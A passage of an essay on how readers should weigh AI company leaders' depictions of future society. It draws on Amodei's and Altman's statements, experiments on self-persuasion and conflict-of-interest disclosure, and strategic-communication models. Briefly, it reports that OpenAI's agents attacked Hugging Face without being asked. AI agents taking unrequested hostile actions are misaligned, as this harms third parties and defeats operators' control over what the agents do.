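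Dario Amodei's pictures of society became less familiar between 2024 and 2026, while Anthropic was moving toward its share sale. This is evidence against the idea that he kept society familiar in 2024 mainly to please investors, because he would then have had more reason to keep doing so as the sale approached. If frightening futures attract investors, the later change could still have been meant to please them, but the familiar society in the 2024 essay would need another explanation.

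### Altman over the same years

Altman asserts more than he argues. He claims that people will find new work, as they did after the industrial revolution, and Amodei's point about farmers is a reply to that. Amodei responds less confidently to Altman's other argument, that people care more about people than about machines, but notes that many already find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. He adds that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors', though this is one story about his own company's product. But Altman offers no evidence in his essay about how many jobs depend on human contact.

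His better argument is that the economy changes slowly, and in August 2026 he admitted that he had underestimated this inertia. The AGI clause had already ended by then, and an executive who needs customers to buy quickly has little to gain from saying how slowly people change. His admission is the best evidence that he sincerely expects some continuity, at least in offices, though it is weaker evidence of what he believed in 2025.

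He seems less sincere when we compare what he told different audiences. He told executives at Davos, who buy software, the reassuring half of his view, and told students at Stanford the worrying half.

Altman has acted on one relevant belief by helping to pay for a trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The trial reported its results in 2024. Someone who funds such a trial probably expects that AI will disrupt work, but that people will still pay rent and a government could send them the money. This is consistent with his essays, in which whole classes of jobs disappear and households carry on. But funding the trial also suited his public image, and people support cash payments for many reasons unrelated to AI.

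### New evidence or new incentives?

Amodei and Altman both changed their message in the autumn of 2026. In January, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Altman agreed and said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Altman called for limits on superintelligence.

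Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, though no one had asked them to.

Amodei's incentives had changed in the same months, because Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described a tension between the call for restraint and the search for capital. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the timing "impeccable" because the public was already worried and Anthropic and OpenAI were far enough ahead to slow down without losing their position. He reports that some readers took the essay for marketing before the share sale, though he chose to take Amodei at his word.

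Amodei's earlier writing suggests that the evidence changed his mind. In January, he said that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The July attack by a swarm of agents is evidence of that kind, and he could not have known in January that it would happen. He has earned some trust by saying what would change his mind and then changing it when that happened.

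However, the evidence doesn't explain everything Amodei changed. In January he objected that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones slowed down, and that nobody could enforce an agreement. The Hugging Face attack makes a slowdown more desirable, but it doesn't make it any easier to hold China to one. This is partly explained by his proposing less than the word "slow" suggests. Training would continue, progress would "still seem fast", and in November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. In January he had already described a route to "slight moderation", in which export controls would give democracies a few years to be more cautious. The change is real but smaller than the two quotations suggest, and his incentives could explain the change in tone as easily as the evidence could.

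Knowing who else agreed helps only slightly. Altman had the strongest evidence, because his own agents had carried out the attack, but he also ran one of the two leading companies. Elon Musk's company trailed both, so he had more to lose from a slowdown that preserved the existing order. He wrote that "Dario is right", though his agreement would count for more if he had given something up by stating it.

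For depictions of society, the first of Amodei's two reasons matters more than the politics. In 2024 he played down AI's help in building better AI, but by September 2026 he saw it as the main cause of a drastic acceleration. The limits he relied on in 2024 apply best to drugs and clinical trials. They seem to have restrained AI research much less, perhaps because so much of it happens on computers. Yet in September Amodei still thought that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". He kept this hopeful picture even though one of the arguments for it had weakened, so readers should ask him to argue for it again.

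### Coming to believe what one argues

These tests can't always distinguish a forecast an author believes from one the author finds useful, because people who need to argue for something often come to believe it.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) measured this at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021. Organizers randomly assigned teams to argue for or against a motion, such as whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement. Debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. 473 debaters from 58 countries filled in 4,854 surveys on 19 motions. Because the assignment was random, any average difference between the two sides' answers had to come from it.

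Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. They also asked whether teams on the same side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured confidence in the case rather than in one's own skill. At the start of the tournament, debaters on the two sides had held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, they differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and by 5.9 points on which side would win. The assigned side made no reliable difference at that stage to how debaters divided money between charities.

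The debate didn't bring the two sides back into agreement. An hour later, the gap on the facts had narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence had widened to about 8. Debaters had listened, since they could now list more arguments for the other side. More experienced and successful debaters shifted less on the facts, but their confidence did not shift less.

The effect is only about a fifth as large as in laboratory experiments, which may have used topics where people are especially easy to sway. On two of the three measures, it is still larger than the gap between left-wing and right-wing debaters.

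The researchers paid debaters for accuracy, and a bonus ten times as large did not significantly reduce the effect. But even the larger prize, €50, gave debaters little reason to examine their beliefs. Under the payment rule, a debater who reports a probability that differs from her real belief by some amount lowers her chance of the prize by the square of that amount. If each side moved half of the 7.2 points, the loss is 0.036 × 0.036, or about 0.13 percentage points, which is worth about six cents. The payments therefore can't quite exclude the possibility that some debaters knowingly leaned toward their own side.

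Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation. Debaters thought of more arguments for the side they had to defend, then judged the question by those arguments. Someone who spends years explaining why AI will be good for society does the same on a much larger scale. Such an author could pass all four tests. He would say the same thing everywhere because he believed it, and would have plenty of arguments because he had spent years collecting them. He might make sacrifices for the belief, and keep it long after it stopped benefiting him.

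A company that wants to persuade people may also have reason to choose a spokesman who believes what he says. Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose opinions happened to match their assigned side.

Unlike the debaters, the executives were not assigned a side. Amodei says he joined the field in 2014 because he had concluded that AI would eventually do more for medicine than he could as a biologist. If so, he held the hopeful belief years before he had a company to promote, and his interest could have strengthened the belief but not created it. The experiments don't show by how much. They measured the effects of fifteen minutes of preparation and an hour of debate, and nobody has run the same comparison on people who have argued one side for a decade and have a financial stake in it.

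## How far should a reader discount a familiar depiction?

Readers can decide how far to discount a familiar depiction without knowing why the author chose it. They only need to estimate how often authors who expect a strange society depict a familiar one anyway. This is useful because readers seldom find out the author's motive, and an author who has argued for one future for ten years may no longer know it.

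### What a depiction reveals about its author

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that an author is equally likely to expect a familiar society or a strange one. Authors who expect a familiar society depict one 95 percent of the time, and otherwise depict a strange one to get attention or improve a plot. If authors who expect a strange society are usually frank, they might depict a familiar one only 10 percent of the time. An author who expects a familiar society is then 9.5 times as likely to depict one as an author who expects a strange society. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by this likelihood ratio gives 9.5 to 1, or about a 90 percent chance that an author who depicts a familiar society expects one.

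Suppose that authors who expect a familiar society depict one 95 percent of the time, and that authors who expect a strange society depict a familiar one 60 percent of the time. With 100 authors of each kind, 155 would depict a familiar society, and 95 of them, or about 61 percent, would expect one. If the 60 percent rose to 95, both kinds of author would depict a familiar society equally often, and a reader would learn nothing from the depiction about what its author expects.

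| How often authors who expect a strange society depict a familiar one | Chance that the author of a familiar depiction expects a familiar society | Chance that the author of a strange depiction expects a strange society |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 60% | 61% | 89% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

In the 60 percent case, a strange depiction is much more informative than a familiar one. Forty percent of authors who expect a strange society depict one, compared with only 5 percent of those who expect a familiar society, so the likelihood ratio is 8 in favor of the author expecting a strange society. This ratio depends on how many authors exaggerate. It would fall to 2 if 20 percent of those who expected a familiar society depicted a strange one for attention, as Artisan did with its billboards.

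Fear of losing credibility, the wish to reassure, the demands of a story and commercial interest can all raise the share in the left-hand column, but by different amounts for different parts of society. A novel needs some kind of household but rarely a particular tax system, so if it includes both a family and today's taxes, the taxes are better evidence of what the author expects. Readers should therefore do the calculation separately for government, law, property, work, family and daily routine. They could reasonably reach 90 percent for one of these and stay at 50 percent for another in the same text.

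The example also leaves out authors who have never thought about the matter. Like the students who gave their aliens legs, they would depict a familiar society nearly every time. If 100 of them are added to the 60 percent case, 255 of the 300 authors depict a familiar society. Only 95 of those 255 expect one, so seeing the depiction raises the probability that its author expects a familiar society from 33 percent to 37 percent.

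### From the author's belief to the future

An author who expects a familiar society can still be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a familiar society and a strange one are equally likely, and that authors expect the right one 65 percent of the time. A reader who knew that an author expected a familiar society would give that outcome a 65 percent chance.

A reader who has only the depiction knows less than one who knows what the author expects. In the 60 percent case, there is a 61 percent chance that the author expects a familiar society and a 39 percent chance that they expect a strange one. The chance that society will stay familiar is then 0.61 × 65 percent plus 0.39 × 35 percent, or about 53 percent, so reading the essay raises the reader's estimate by three points. Even if authors were as frank as in the 10 percent case, the estimate would reach only 62 percent.

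More essays add evidence only if their authors could have been wrong separately. Ten familiar depictions by authors who formed their views independently would raise the reader's confidence to about 80 percent. If all ten authors took their view from the same social circle, it should stay much closer to 53 percent. The people who run AI companies read and respond to one another's essays, so ten depictions from them provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

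### Advice from a speaker with a known bias

This arithmetic treats authors' habits as fixed, but authors can adapt to what readers believe, and readers can adapt in turn. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out where this process settles. In its model, a speaker with private information sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The speaker prefers a somewhat different decision from the one that is best for the listener. As a result, the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, however precisely the speaker knows it.

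Suppose a future society's strangeness is measured from 0 to 1, where 0 is the society of 2026 and 1 is a society in which a present-day reader would recognize nothing. Before reading the depiction, the reader considers every value equally likely. The author knows the true value but wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 too low, perhaps to keep the reader calm. Each has a loss equal to the square of the difference between the reader's estimate and the estimate they want.

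The author can't convey the value just by stating a number. If readers believed exact numbers, an author who knew that the value was 0.6 would say 0.5. Readers who noticed this would add 0.1, authors would start to say 0.4, and so on until readers could learn nothing from the numbers.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose authors say either "fairly familiar" or "very strange", and readers take these to mean below 0.7 and above 0.7. The reader's best estimates are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.35 and 0.85. No author then gains by choosing the wrong phrase:

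- If the true value is 0.6, the author wants the reader to think 0.5. That is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so the author says "fairly familiar".
- If it is 0.75, the author wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85. The author says "very strange" despite wanting to calm the reader, because the other phrase would mislead the reader too much.
- If it is exactly 0.7, the author wants 0.6, which is equally far from both estimates.

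A third phrase would not work. An author on the border between two ranges has no preference between them only if the upper range is shorter than the lower one by 0.4, which is four times the bias. Ranges of 0.7 and 0.3 meet this condition and add up to 1, but with three ranges, the top one would need a length below zero. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the second range would have to be shorter than the first by at least 1, which leaves no room for it, so the author conveys nothing.

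An unbiased author limited to the same two phrases would divide them at 0.5, and "fairly familiar" would mean about 0.25. The bias raises the correct reading to 0.35, so the correct discount is only 0.1. The two phrases still cut the reader's expected squared error by 63 percent, but at a bias of 0.2 they would cut it by just 27 percent. As in Morris's model, a reader who applies the correct discount is right on average but knows less than a frank author could have told them.

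A reader has to know an author's bias to discount a depiction by the right amount. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain points out that Sobel and Crawford did not examine listeners who lack full information about the speaker's incentives. Readers of essays on AI are in that position, and may not even know the direction of the bias, since a company may want different audiences to expect different futures.

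### How readers handle silence

In Sobel and Crawford's model, the speaker may say anything, true or false. Many authors would rather not lie, so they leave things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists study such omissions with a separate family of models, in which speakers can withhold information but not lie.

In these models, listeners should be able to work out what a silent speaker is hiding. For example, sellers might know their products' scores on a scale from 1 to 5, be able to prove them, and want buyers to guess high. If buyers guess 3 whenever a seller is silent, sellers with a 4 or a 5 will show their scores. The remaining sellers have an average score of 2, so buyers lower their guess to 2. Sellers with a 3 then show their scores too, and the guess falls to 1.5. Sellers with a 2 now do the same, leaving only those with a 1 silent.

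*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests this prediction in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and could disclose or withhold it. The other, the receiver, had to act without knowing what the sender had withheld. The researchers also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

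An author who knows that readers fill gaps with the present can exploit this by describing families and leaving out who owns the robots. The reader of an essay about 2036 also gets no feedback for ten years. But readers shouldn't assume the worst whenever an author is silent, as buyers in the model do when a seller is silent. The seller knows what he is withholding. An essayist may have no idea what will happen to inheritance, or may have run out of space. Even an essayist who has a belief about inheritance couldn't prove it.

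### Telling readers about the motive

Perhaps readers would do better if they knew about the author's interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and then estimated how much money it held. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator.

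Estimators guessed the value of jars that held $18.16 on average, and the researchers paid them all for accuracy. The researchers also paid one group of advisers for their estimators' accuracy, and told those estimators so. They paid the other advisers more when the estimator guessed too high. Only half of the estimators with these advisers saw a note about this incentive, in large, bold type directly below the adviser's suggestion.

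| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator not told | Adviser paid for high guesses, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
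| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more when they knew that the estimator had seen the warning. Estimators who saw it moved about $2.50 further from the suggestion than those who did not, although a difference of that size could easily have been chance. But the suggestions had gone up by $4.00, so estimators ended up with larger errors and probably with less money.

The warned estimators' average guess, $18.14, was almost exactly right only by accident. Nearly everyone underestimated how much the jars held, so inflated advice pulled the average toward the true value. Individual guesses were so scattered that the typical warned estimator did worse.

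Cain suggests two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers who expect a discount may inflate their advice to make up for it, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Either reason could apply to a chief executive who begins an essay by admitting that he sells AI. Amodei's list of pitfalls is a disclosure of this kind. The experiment doesn't show that he exaggerated in response, but the list isn't a reason for readers to be less skeptical.

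A follow-up experiment with 261 people removed some of the oddities. Advisers helped estimators judge the sale prices of four houses near the university, and each pair stayed together for all four. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden interest in high estimates suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose that interest suggested $255,000.

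The effect on the people receiving advice is less certain. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the main study from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their interest, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure made the people they advised discount more, guess higher or become less accurate. In other experiments, she had found that disclosure made advisers less biased in some settings. So disclosure doesn't always backfire, but the evidence that it protects anyone is weak.

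In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) explain the disagreement by arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An executive who sincerely believes in the future he sells would give readers no such signal. Cain also cites research in which patients readily agreed that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor.

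Readers may fail to resist a source's influence even when they know its direction. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States. Before answering, each student saw a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some also read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. The figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who has just read an essay full of elections and payrolls may likewise be unable to imagine 2036 without them.

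### False facts in stories

Readers learn from fiction even though they know the author made it up. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, gave people stories that contained false statements about the real world, then tested their general knowledge. In experiments of this kind, some people repeat even obvious errors, such as the claim that St. Petersburg is the capital of Russia, though they repeat obscure ones more often.

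Marsh and Fazio tried three ways to prevent this. They first warned students that the stories contained errors, which did not help. They then gave warned readers stories at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade level, in case easier text left more attention for checking, but that did not help either. In the third experiment, readers had to press a key whenever they noticed an error. They then repeated fewer errors, but according to Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, they still repeated 5 percent of the errors they had noticed.

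These were errors about the present, which readers could in principle have caught from memory. Nobody can catch an error about 2036 that way, so stories about the future may be harder to resist. But people may also treat a claim about the future as fiction more readily than a claim about Russia. The experiments did not test this, though they do suggest that checking a text claim by claim works better than reading it with general suspicion.

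### What a motive cannot show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Suppose a landlord argues that a bridge is unsafe because three of its bolts have rusted through. He may want the bridge closed to keep traffic away from his building, but anyone can check the bolts. His motive matters only for claims others must take on trust, such as a report that he heard the bridge creak at night.

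Amodei's claims can be split in the same way. His point that finding drugs faster does not shorten the regulators' review is true regardless of who makes it, and a reader can ask the regulators how long a review takes. But when Amodei says that the pace he describes is close to the fastest society can absorb, the reader must rely mostly on his judgment, so his position as head of an AI company is relevant.

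A motive can still lead an author to print only the sound arguments on one side, so a reader should look for the ones left out. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, can compare their case for slow adoption with Amodei's case for faster adoption. Amodei sells AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor had a reputation as skeptics to protect, but neither fact settles who is right.

Readers can also discount too much. If a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that elections will survive and then decides that an essay promising elections is worthless as evidence, the estimate should stay at 50 percent, not fall to 20 because the author seemed eager to reassure. A familiar depiction is evidence of upheaval only if authors who expect upheaval produce such depictions more often than authors who expect continuity do. That is possible, since people who expect nothing unusual may not bother to write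 about it, but a reader would need evidence for it before treating calm essays, as well as alarming ones, as signs of upheaval.

Some readers also discount the same motive twice, for example by subtracting another ten points from the 61 percent in the example above because the author runs a company. The 60 percent used to calculate it already allows for authors who want to seem credible, calm the public or sell shares.

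### A procedure and an invented passage

Imagine that the head of a company that sells AI to accounting firms posts this on her website:

> By 2036, AI will do most scientific research. People will still vote, raise their own children and mow the lawn on Saturday mornings. The courts will be as busy as ever, because neighbors who want the same strip of land will still need someone else to rule on it, however clever their advisers are. Many accountants will have found other work, but most will earn less than they do now. Some of the firms that buy our software will have no reason to exist.

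Suppose that in the same year she told accountants at a trade fair that AI would never replace them, and told investors that by 2036 most households would live partly on a public payment.

1. Separate what she says will stay the same from what she leaves out. She says that voting, child-rearing, courts and lawns will continue. She doesn't say whether elected officials will control the machines, who will own them, whether people will marry, or who will own the house behind the lawn. A reader will tend to supply today's answers, and should cross them out and leave these questions at the odds they had before.

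2. Look for reasons, and judge them without regard to her motives. She gives one only for the courts. It is a decent argument that people will still need someone to settle disputes, but neighbors might accept a ruling from a machine, so it does not show that there will be human judges. For voting, the reader has only her word. Almost anyone in her position would write that sentence. If 85 percent of those who expected elections to end would write it, compared with 95 percent of those who expected them to last, the reader should go from 50 to about 53 percent. (These figures are invented too.)

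3. Compare what she told different audiences, which is also one of the four tests of sincerity. Her remark at the trade fair conflicts with the essay, and she made it to people she hoped would buy her software, so it deserves the least weight. What she told investors doesn't contradict the essay, since people can have jobs and still receive a public payment. But it shows that she expects a larger change in government and income than the essay reveals, and someone who read only the essay would have pictured households that live on wages.

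4. Give the most weight to what she had reason not to say. Accountants will read that they are going to earn less, and some of her customers will read that their firms will disappear, which could cost her orders. If 20 percent of executives who expected this would admit it, but only 2 percent of those who did not would claim it, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the reader should go from 50 to 91 percent that she means it. The reader should first check whether the admission helps her with someone else, since investors may like to hear that her software can replace expensive staff. An admission can also make an author seem more trustworthy in general. Cain cites a finding that managers who disclose bad news about future earnings gain credibility, at least for a while. Her frankness about accountants' pay is evidence of what she expects for accountants' pay, and the sentence about voting should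 stay at 53 percent.
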